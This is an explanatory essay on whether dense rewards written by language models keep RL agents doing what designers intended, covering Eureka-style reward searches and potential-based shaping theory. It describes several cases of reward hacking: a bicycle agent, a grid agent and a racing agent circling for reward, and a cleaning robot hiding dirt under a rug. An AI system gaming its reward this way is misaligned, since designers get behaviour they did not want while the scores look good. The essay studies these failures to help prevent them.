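# Whether Dense Rewards Written by Language Models Preserve the Behavior Their Designers Intended

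## Sparse rewards, dense rewards and the designer's intention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. The simplest approach for a designer is to reward only the finished task, but an agent that almost never finishes the task then has almost nothing to learn from. So designers add smaller rewards along the way, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write many of these. The added rewards can make learning much faster, but they can also change what the agent does, sometimes so badly that it hardly ever finishes the task.

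### A key, a door and a goal

In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid-world test problems, a wall splits a square into two rooms. The agent and a key start in the first room. The agent has to pick up the key, unlock a door in the wall and walk to a goal tile in the second room. In the 8×8 version, the two rooms together measure six cells by six, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), and the positions of the wall, door, key and agent change with each episode (one full attempt at the task).

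The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: where the agent stands and which way it faces, where the key is, whether the door is open. At each step the agent takes an *action*. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, list the seven that MiniGrid offers: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. (Strictly, the agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid, so its policy works from what it sees rather than from the full state.)

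DoorKey gives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward for reaching the goal after t steps as 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit. An agent that reaches the goal at half the limit therefore receives 0.55, and an agent that fails receives 0.

To compare policies one needs a single number per episode, and that number is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones weighted down:

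G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward on the 20th step counts for about 83% of its full value, and one on the 200th step for about 14%. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the choice of γ with a corridor of three cells that has an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward of 1. For an agent in the middle cell, both directions are worth 0 at γ = 0, because only the next reward counts. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward and the agent can always turn back, so both directions are worth 1. At γ = 0.9, heading for the rewarded exit is worth 0.9 and heading away about 0.73, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route.

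An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. More than one policy can be optimal. In DoorKey, an agent that needs to face the other way can turn left twice or right twice, and neither is better. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward, so a different reward may have different optimal policies.

### What a random explorer learns

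An untrained agent acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. If every episode ends with a reward of 0, no action looks better than any other, so the algorithm has no basis for changing the agent's behavior.

An agent acting at random is unlikely to solve DoorKey. If a direct solution takes twenty actions, an agent that chooses evenly among seven actions would produce that exact sequence about once in 80 quadrillion tries. Its chance of solving the task is much higher than that, because many less direct sequences also work and the agent gets more than twenty steps. *From Actions to Words* (2025) reports a success rate of 0.00 for a random agent on Unlock, a shorter MiniGrid task that ends at the door, over episodes of 70 steps.

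*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the time random exploration needs to find a sparse reward can be calculated exactly. An agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest sits in the bottom right corner, and the agent can open it only by moving right N times in a row. An agent that flips a coin at each step does this with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average, which is about a thousand for N = 10, a million for N = 20, and 1.1 quadrillion for N = 50 (the paper mistakenly says "over a quintillion"). Yet an agent that moves right whenever it knows which action does so needs at most N episodes. The difficulty therefore comes from random exploration as much as from the sparse reward, and a better exploration method could reduce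 it.

Wang and colleagues tried both remedies on DoorKey. They trained agents for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and measured the success rate over the last 100. With only the reward at the goal, agents succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on a 5×5 grid and 2.3% on the 8×8 grid, presumably because wandering reaches the goal often enough on the smaller one. Adding a general-purpose bonus for visiting unfamiliar states gave a success rate of 0.1% on the larger grid, and none of the other bonus strengths they tried raised it above 1%. With hand-written rewards for the steps of the task, agents succeeded in 100% of episodes.

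A *dense* reward gives the agent feedback at many points along the way, and a *sparse* reward gives it only at the end. The usual way to make a sparse reward dense is to keep it as the *base reward* R and add a *shaping term* F, so that the agent trains on R + F. In DoorKey, F might be +0.2 for picking up the key. Shaping doesn't always help. On FourRooms, a MiniGrid task where the agent only has to find its way through four rooms to a goal, Wang and colleagues got 27.2% success without shaping and 17.7% with hand-written shaping.

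### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known warning about added rewards predates language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, according to a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the half of each circle that ran towards the goal and received no punishment on the other half.

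Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of -1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move along the row toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever then earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

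Whether the best policy still reaches the goal depends on the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.99, shuttling endlessly from the second position is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 102, so the best policy still finishes. At γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and riding to the goal about 104, so the best policy never finishes. The bonus is 3 points in both cases. A designer who looked only at its size, or tested it only at γ = 0.99, would miss the problem.

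In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping terms that are not differences in a potential, a number assigned to each state that usually represents progress. When a shaping term is a difference in potential, an agent that retreats loses the reward it gained by advancing. They proved that adding such a term does not change the optimal policies.

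The same mistake appears in rewards that language models write. In the DoorKey experiments of Wang and colleagues, one such reward gave the agent +0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. Reaching the goal gives a reward of at most 1, which the agent can match by taking fifty forward steps.

### What the designer wants, the base reward and the generated reward

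Neither of these agents did what its designer wanted, but the program did not contain the designer's intention. It contained a base reward, which was the designer's attempt to state the task, and an added reward, which was meant only to help the agent learn the task. In the bicycle experiment, people wrote the added reward. An added reward is a *generated reward* when a language model writes it, scores the agent's behavior directly, or supplies the preference labels it is learned from. The designer's intention, the base reward and the generated reward can each conflict with the other two.

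Even specialists often write base rewards that don't match what they want. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues ran eight simple sanity checks on rewards from published work on self-driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a toy world in which the sparse reward, the dense reward and the designer's intention are distinct, though Osei, not a language model, wrote the shaping term. A cleaning robot moves on a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, which is what Osei wants, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The base reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty, so a cell covered by a rug counts as clean. The shaping term rewards the robot for getting closer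 to the nearest dirt or, when it is carrying some, to the bin. This term has the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved does not change which policies are optimal.

After 500 episodes of training, the robot's final policy scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, but it had used the rug twice and delivered nothing. Osei also scripted two policies by hand and compared them over 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the policy that always delivers it averaged 23.9. The base reward therefore barely distinguishes hiding dirt from delivering it, and a shaping term consistent with the base reward cannot distinguish them either. One trained agent on one layout is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a shaping term can be sound even when the base reward is bad.

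### What "preserving behavior" can mean

Even if the base reward is fine, a guarantee that the added term preserves behavior could mean several things. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the objects that one can compute from a reward and the changes to the reward that leave each one unchanged, which differ from object to object. For shaping, the two objects that matter most are the set of optimal policies and the *policy ordering*, the ranking of all policies by expected return.

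An added reward term can leave the optimal policies unchanged but reorder the others. For example, suppose a version of DoorKey pays exactly 1 at the goal, with no discounting, and a designer adds a one-time bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key. The optimal policies stay the same, because every policy that always reaches the goal now collects 1.5, the maximum possible. But the ranking of two worse policies can change. One policy picks up the key and reaches the goal in 30% of episodes, and never touches the key in the rest. Another picks up the key every time and then stands still. The first policy scores higher under the base reward, 0.3 to 0, but the second scores higher with the bonus, 0.5 to 0.45.

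This matters mainly because training usually stops well short of the optimum. The designer then gets an imperfect policy that scored higher on the training reward than other imperfect policies did.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that potential-based terms preserve the ordering of policies as well as the optimum. This doesn't determine how well an agent performs after a given amount of training. They trained an agent to cross a 25×25 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and used the true optimal value of each cell as the potential, which ought to be the best guidance any potential can give. The learning algorithm keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each cell, and Müller and Kudenko varied the initial value of these estimates. When the estimates all started at 0, the agent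 learned fast but took a long time to settle. Starting them at 0.01 fixed this problem. When they started at −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. The task, the optimal policies and the ordering were identical in all four runs. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes invariance as a statement about the end point of learning, not its speed, and notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

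Designers add a shaping term to change how the agent behaves after a finite amount of training. The jump from 2.3% to 100% on DoorKey is such a change, and it was intended. Hand-written bonuses for keys and doors usually come with no proof about the optimal policy, either. A shaping term can work without any guarantee, and even the strongest guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will learn the task within the training budget.

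### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates a formal version by Skalse and colleagues, which compares a proxy reward with the true reward. The proxy is "unhackable" if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This condition applies to how the rewards rank policies, not just to which policy is best. The key bonus fails it because moving from the erratic policy to the timid one raises the return with the bonus and lowers the return without it.

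The definition applies in two places. In the first, the base reward serves as the true reward and the shaped reward as its proxy. An agent can then game the added term to score well on the shaped reward while scoring badly on the base reward, as the bicycle agent and the agent that walked in circles for 0.02 a step both did. Anyone can detect this by logging the base reward separately.

An agent can also game the *base reward*, in which case the base reward is high and the log doesn't show the problem. Osei's robot did this, as did the game-playing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which went around in circles instead of finishing a race. Its behavior looks like the bicycle's, but the fault was in the game's own reward, so it needed a different base reward, whereas deleting a shaping term would have fixed the bicycle. To discover this, somebody had to watch the agent play or measure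 whether it finished.

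## How language models produce dense rewards

Most of the recent work on robots and games has the language model write the reward as a program, though a model can also supply preference labels or direct scores. For DoorKey, the program might look like this:

```python
def shaped_reward(base, before, now, memory):
    key = door = 0.0
    if now.has_key and not memory["key"]:
        key, memory["key"] = 0.2, True
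    if now.door_open and not memory["door"]:
        door, memory["door"] = 0.3, True
    near = 0.05 * (before.goal_distance - now.goal_distance)
    time = -0.001
    return base + key + door + near + time
```

The simulator runs this function after every step. `base` is the task's own reward for reaching the goal. The `key` and `door` terms reward the two things the agent has to do first, and `memory` ensures that the agent receives each of these rewards only once per episode. `near` is positive when the agent moves closer to the goal and negative when it moves farther away. `time` subtracts a small amount at every step to discourage delay.

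The last line adds the model's terms to the base reward. Without `base` in the sum, the function would replace the base reward, as the best-known systems do, and the agent would train on the model's terms alone. Policy invariance, the guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same as under the base reward, is meaningful only when there is a base reward to add to.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the search procedure that most later systems modify. It works as follows:

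1. GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as making a simulated ant run forward as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. A script strips out the rest, including any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions independently of each other. Each must return the total reward and, separately, the value of every term. Some candidates crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
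3. Each working candidate trains one policy with PPO.
4. A *fitness function*, which people wrote for each task, scores the trained policies. For the ant, it measures how far the ant advances per step.
5. For the best candidate, a program compiles a report that lists the fitness and the value of each term at intervals during training. Ma and colleagues call this "reward reflection". Standard advice accompanies the report: rewrite everything if success stays near zero, rescale or drop a term that hardly changes during training, and shrink a term that dwarfs the others.
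6. GPT-4 reads the best candidate and its report, and writes the next 16.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, for a total of 400 candidates per task. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. They reported that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because the detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in another, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The 52% comes from a scale on which training directly on the fitness function scores 0 and training on the expert's reward scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which kept a few very high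 scores from dominating the average but also counted any score below 0 as 0. The PPO settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

Both the repeated rounds and the reports helped. Two rounds of 16 candidates gave better rewards than 32 candidates written at once. When the model saw only the fitness scores and not the values of the separate terms, the average normalized score on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6%.

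### Text2Reward and the newer searches

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), published a month before Eureka, relies on a person's comments instead of a large batch of candidate rewards. The language model receives an instruction, a compact description of the environment as Python classes, a list of useful functions and sometimes a working reward from a similar task. If its code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, which reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a user watches a video of the policy and comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the reward.

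On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better, without any user comments. Comments helped when a first attempt failed or the instruction was vague. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the model had also seen an example reward. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, the instruction didn't specify which way up its body should be, and a user clarified this after seeing the video.

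Newer systems mostly change how the search uses earlier candidates. Eureka builds each batch on the best candidate from the batch before, so a bad batch gives the next one a worse starting point. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and prompts the model in three roles. An "Explorer" proposes new kinds of terms, a "Guardian" makes cautious adjustments to the best reward, and an "Evolver" combines two rewards from the pool. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth.

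R²E scored higher than Eureka on all six tasks in Chang and colleagues' main table, where both methods used the same language model. On a scale where the expert's reward scores 1, R²E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. More than half of R²E's total comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The expert's reward has a success rate of only 12% on that task, so R²E's 100% success rate gives it a score of 8.1. Capping scores at 3, as Ma and colleagues did, would narrow the gap considerably, with averages of 1.64 for R²E and 1.44 for Eureka.

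*RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree and decides which branch to extend. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, found that 77% of the 684 candidates produced by a search of this type over seven tasks were wasted, because they neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. They instead let an AI agent read the whole record and decide what to try next. The scoring program runs outside the agent's environment, so the agent cannot start it or change the recorded scores. All these searches still train a policy for every candidate, which is the step that uses the most compute.

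### What selects the winner

Li and colleagues write the search problem as

R* = argmax F(A(R)), over all candidate rewards R

where A is the learning algorithm, A(R) is the policy it produces from R, and F is the measure of success. Eureka and R²E solve the same problem. The agent trains on R and never on F, which only determines which R survives. The designer's intention therefore enters in two places, the task description and F, and where they conflict the search favors F.

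The appendix to the Eureka paper includes task descriptions that conflict with their fitness functions. In one task, two robot hands are supposed to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the fitness function registers success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. A policy that held the kettle in the right place and never tipped it would count as fully successful. Two other tasks are both described as closing an open door, but one defines success as a handle distance above 0.5 and the other as a distance below 0.5. Unless the variable means different things in the two tasks, the search rewards the opposite of the described behavior in one of them.

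The search also doesn't check whether a term does what its name suggests. One Eureka reward in the paper, for turning an object in a robot hand, includes a penalty for spinning it too fast. As printed, the penalty is greatest just above the speed limit of 0.5 and shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 1.5, it is less than 1% of its maximum. The search can still select a reward with a backward term if the policy trained with it scores well.

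Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want. In one experiment, the model designed a reward for a running humanoid using a person's comments instead of the automatic report. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting policy to Eureka's original best, although it ran slightly slower. The fitness function for this task is speed, so the preferred policy would have scored lower than the original.

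In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed the human-written measure from the search. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the robot and the objective, without source code. A language model chooses what to measure, then writes one program to compute the measurement and another to rank the candidates by it. It does this three times, and the three "analyzers" vote on the winner of each round.

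They ran ten searches per task on five tasks, and ran Eureka ten times as well, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. These are the forward speeds on the ant task, averaged over four random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in training) that the search had not used:

| Reward | Best of ten searches | Average of ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's original reward | 7.04 (no search) | 7.04 (no search) |
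| Eureka | 7.82 | 5.55 |
| LEARN-Opt | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| LEARN-Opt with a human-written metric | 7.49 | 7.01 |

LEARN-Opt's best search beat the original reward, but its average search did much worse. With a human-written metric, the average search almost matched the original. Searching with model-written metrics can therefore find a good reward, but not reliably, at least on this task.

Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running several searches and keeping the best result. They identified the best result with human-written metrics, which they also used to settle on three analyzers. Someone without such metrics would need another way to identify the best result.

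Luck in training also makes it harder to choose the best reward. On the cabinet task, policies trained on LEARN-Opt's best reward had the drawer open 82% of the time with the random seed used during the search, but only 52% on average with four new seeds. Eureka also tests each candidate with a single training run, so it may pick a reward whose one run happened to go well. *MLREF* (2026) repeats its whole search three times per task and keeps the best reward, which guards against a bad search. It then trains on that reward with five seeds, which gives a fairer estimate of how good the reward is.

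Some behavior is hard to measure with a formula. A robot dog that is supposed to trot can drag its hind legs and still earn a high reward for moving forward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a video-language model to describe what each trained policy does, then selects the policy whose description best matches the request.

In one test, a simulated ant had to walk sideways like a crab. Text2Reward's policy scored 65% on a measure based on foot contacts, but a video-language model rated its match to the request only 2.7 out of 5. ROOT's policy scored lower on foot contacts, at 48%, but higher on the model's rating, at 4.4. That rating favors ROOT, because the same kind of feedback guided its search. Human judgments are better evidence, and people preferred ROOT by a modest margin, in 51–63% of pairwise comparisons.

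*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes a method that selects among rewards and also trains the model that writes them. The model is itself rewarded according to how well the resulting policies perform. Any flaw in the performance measure therefore affects both which rewards the model learns to propose and which are selected.

### Preference labels and direct scores

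A model can also judge behavior without writing any reward code. With preference labels, the model receives a description of the goal and two images, states or stretches of behavior, and answers which is better. A smaller network, the *reward model*, then learns to give each situation a number r that agrees with the labels. The usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

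so if A's reward is higher by 1, the labeler should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the labels, and the agent then trains on r.

Cardenoso and Caarls describe several ways to produce rewards from a model's comparisons. RL-VLM-F has a vision-language model choose which of two images is closer to the goal. LLM4PG converts numerical records of behavior into text so that a language model can compare them. While the agent trains, ONI uses a language model on a separate server to rank captions of what the agent sees. Motif, a system for the computer game NetHack, also learns its reward from a language model's preferences between captions.

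The labels determine only the differences in reward between situations. Adding 5 to every situation's reward changes none of the probabilities above, but it can change what the agent does. If the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, an extra 5 per step gives it a reason to avoid the goal. The designer still has to choose the zero point and the scale.

Direct scoring skips the reward model. In a system by Kwon and colleagues, the prompt describes the desired behavior, and the language model's judgment of what the agent did becomes the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, or vectors, that can be compared. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vector u for the current image and the vector v for a description of the goal:

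r = u·v / (|u||v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ELLM does something similar with text alone, rewarding the agent when a description of what it just did resembles a step in a language model's plan. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses ELLM for comparison.

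A direct score requires running a model throughout training. Sadikoglu and colleagues used about 98 million simulation steps to train one policy on one of their simulators, and calling a large language model at every step would be impractical (a small model such as CLIP needs much less compute). Reward code requires the language model only to write the code. As *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) points out, people can also read and debug the code. A reader could spot the backward spin penalty in Eureka's reward in a few minutes, whereas the same mistake inside a reward model would show up only in its outputs.

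### Adding to the base reward or replacing it

Papers in this field often call any dense reward "shaped", whether or not it is added to another reward. Text2Reward has "reward shaping" in its title, but its agents train only on the reward that the generated code computes. The table shows what the agent trains on in each system and whether the task has another reward that could serve as a reference.

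| System | The agent trains on | Available reference |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | Generated code only | The fitness function |
| Text2Reward (Xie and colleagues) | Generated code only | Expert-written rewards for manipulation, none for locomotion |
| LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso and Caarls) | Generated code only | The simulator's original reward |
| R²E (Chang and colleagues) | Generated code only | The task metric |
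| ROOT (Sadikoglu and colleagues) | Generated code only | None for the requested gaits, only a description in words |
| Wang and colleagues, grid worlds | Output of a function that receives the base reward | The reward at the goal |
| Wang and colleagues, locomotion | Generated code only | The simulator's default reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Success bonus plus a generated term | The success bonus |

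A reward learned from preference labels can replace the environment reward or be added to it. In standard preference learning, the agent trains on the learned reward alone. LAPP, which learns from a language model's preferences between stretches of robot behavior, normally adds the learned reward to a hand-written environment reward. Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the environment reward to make LAPP comparable with the other systems in their experiments, so their agents trained only on the learned reward.

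When a system replaces the base reward, researchers can sometimes construct a reference for comparison afterwards. Ma and colleagues trained some baseline agents directly on the fitness function, so it can serve as a base reward R. If G is the generated reward, then G − R is the term that would have to be added to R to get G. Nothing in Eureka's search makes it likely that this term preserves R's optimal policies. The search establishes only that one policy trained on G scored well on R. For a robot that should wave a leg or trot, there may be no R, and then the question of whether G preserves R's optimal policies has no answer.

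Systems that add to the base reward differ in how firmly they keep it. In the grid-world experiments of Wang and colleagues, the generated function takes the base reward as an input and returns the final reward. The function can leave the base reward out, so one has to read the code to know whether it adds to the base reward or replaces it. Zhang and colleagues have the model write only a measure of progress, which serves as a potential function. A fixed formula turns this measure into a shaping term and adds the success bonus, so the model cannot drop the base reward.

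## Potential-based shaping: the theorem and its conditions

To build the kind of shaping term that Ng, Harada and Russell studied, a designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the base reward R plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In DoorKey, Φ might be 0 at the start, 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0.5 once the door is open. At γ = 0.99, picking up the key adds 0.198 to the reward, and dropping it subtracts 0.2.

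Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term F to the base reward R leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential Φ (sufficiency). This holds even if Φ is badly wrong, with its highest values in a corner where there is nothing to do. They also proved that any other kind of added term changes the optimal policies for some combination of environment and base reward (necessity). Sufficiency has conditions, mostly about how episodes end, which follow from the proof.

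### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an episode runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops at s_T after T steps. With discounting, the shaping term adds to the return

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step,
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second step,
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) at the third step,

and so on. Each step subtracts what the step before it added. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, carries this "telescoping" sum to the end of the episode, where only two pieces are left:

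shaped return = base return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can affect γ^T Φ(s_T), because they help determine where and when the episode stops, but not Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that the γ^T Φ(s_T) term vanishes in a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to remove the term by setting the potential of the final state to 0. Every policy's return from s₀ then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

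The same sum works from any point in the middle of an episode. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. With shaping it becomes

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Suppose that in a state with a potential of 0.5, moving forward is worth 0.7 and turning left is worth 0.6. Shaping subtracts the potential from both values, leaving 0.2 and 0.1, so moving forward is still better by 0.1. Klassen notes that the same subtraction applies for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy whose return is 0.05 below the best under the base reward is also 0.05 below the best under the shaped reward.

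The original proof, which Klassen reproduces, uses the Bellman equation. This equation sets the optimal value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping the terms shows that Q − Φ solves the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. The proof also holds when the outcomes of actions are random.

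The telescoping sum holds even if the agent sees only part of the state. The DoorKey agent sees only a small patch of the grid, but the program that computes the potential can use the full grid, because the terms cancel along any path the agent takes.

Klassen also shows how a potential fixes the bonus in the row of positions that stood in for the bicycle. The four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9. Without discounting, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. A step forward and back therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

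The potential works like height, in that a hiker who walks in a loop gains no height overall. Jenner and colleagues make this analogy precise by treating the shaping term as the gradient of the potential. With discounting, however, a cycle of states can earn a net benefit from shaping where the potential is negative, as it is when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle can do so, which isn't quite true. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −0.5 earns 0.005 per step from shaping. This might look like an exploit in a log, but standing there forever earns 0.5 in total, which is −Φ(s), and every other behavior from that state earns the same total from shaping.

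### An example with three states

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, which proposes using a language model's progress scores as the potential, tests the theorem on a task small enough to solve by hand. The task has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the episode ends at s₂. The action "forward" moves the agent from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂, with a reward of 1 for entering s₂. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and always puts the agent in s₀, even from s₁. The discount factor is 0.9.

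An agent that starts in s₀ and follows a fixed rule can do one of three things:

- It can go forward twice and finish, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- It can choose "stay" in s₀ forever, for a return of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.
- It can go forward to s₁, choose "stay" there, and repeat this forever. The return V satisfies V = 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9V), which gives about −0.47.

Finishing is clearly best. Let the potential be 1 in every state, including s₂. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 to the reward at each step. Finishing takes two steps, so its return falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.71. The other two returns fall to −2 and about −1.47, so shaping lowers the value of the best policy without changing which policy is best.

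However, the three returns fell by different amounts. The return from finishing fell by 0.19, while the returns from the other two behaviors each fell by 1. They differ because the terminal state s₂ has a potential of 1, which leaves γ²Φ(s₂) = 0.81 in the return of a policy that finishes. With a potential of 0 in s₂ and 1 elsewhere, all three returns fall by 1.

The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials in the paper's test, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the base reward. But a much smaller potential can change it. If Φ is −2 in s₂ and 0 elsewhere, finishing now returns 0.9 + 0.81 × (−2) = −0.72. Going back and forth between s₀ and s₁ still returns −0.47, because the agent never reaches s₂, so the best policy is never to finish. The same is true for any terminal potential below about −1.70. Changing the potentials of s₀ and s₁ wouldn't change which policy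 is best, because it would shift all three returns by the same −Φ(s₀).

| Behavior from s₀ | Base reward only | Φ = 1 everywhere | Φ = 1, but 0 in s₂ | Φ = 0, but −2 in s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.90 | 0.71 | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Back and forth forever | −0.47 | −1.47 | −1.47 | −0.47 |
| "Stay" in s₀ forever | −1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

### Where the episode ends

The last column is consistent with the theorem for tasks that never end. The example becomes such a task if the agent stays in s₂ forever and keeps receiving the shaping term. Each further step there gives a reward of 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2. Discounted to the start, these rewards total 1.62, which cancels the −1.62 from entering s₂. A program that stops the episode at s₂ leaves them out. If the potential of s₂ is 0, these later rewards are also 0, so stopping there doesn't change the total.

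Grześ gives an example with two goals. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can step to one goal with a reward of 0 or to another with a reward of 100. If the first goal has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent gets more shaped reward by choosing the first goal, even though its original reward is 0.

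In an earlier thesis, Grześ had recommended giving no shaping reward on the final step. That doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then stops one step earlier and leaves γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) in the return, and the agent can also influence the next-to-last state. The solution is to keep the shaping reward on the final step but set Φ(s_T) = 0, so that this step subtracts the whole potential of the state before it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* includes this rule in its definition of a potential function, which must be 0 in terminal states.

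In DoorKey, with a potential of 0.5 once the door is open, the step onto the goal tile earns the base reward minus 0.5. The subtraction only cancels the shaping reward the agent received earlier for the key and the door. A designer might want to delete it because it looks like a punishment for success, but that would turn those earlier rewards into ordinary bonuses.

Grześ finds an exception when there is no discounting. The goals can then all share the same nonzero potential, because every finished episode gains the same amount. This is why the row of positions could have a potential of 9 at its only goal. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually, because otherwise returns could be infinite. With discounting, a nonzero potential matters even if there is only one goal, because γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on how long the agent takes. A positive terminal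 potential encourages the agent to finish sooner, and a negative one encourages it to delay, as in the three-state example.

Most simulators also stop an episode when it reaches a step limit. By Grześ's argument, the state where this happens is also final, so its potential must be 0 in that episode. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it.

The two imperfect DoorKey policies from earlier show why this matters. The first reaches the goal in 30% of episodes and does not pick up the key in the rest. The second picks up the key and does nothing more, but it ranked higher when picking up the key earned a one-time bonus of 0.5.

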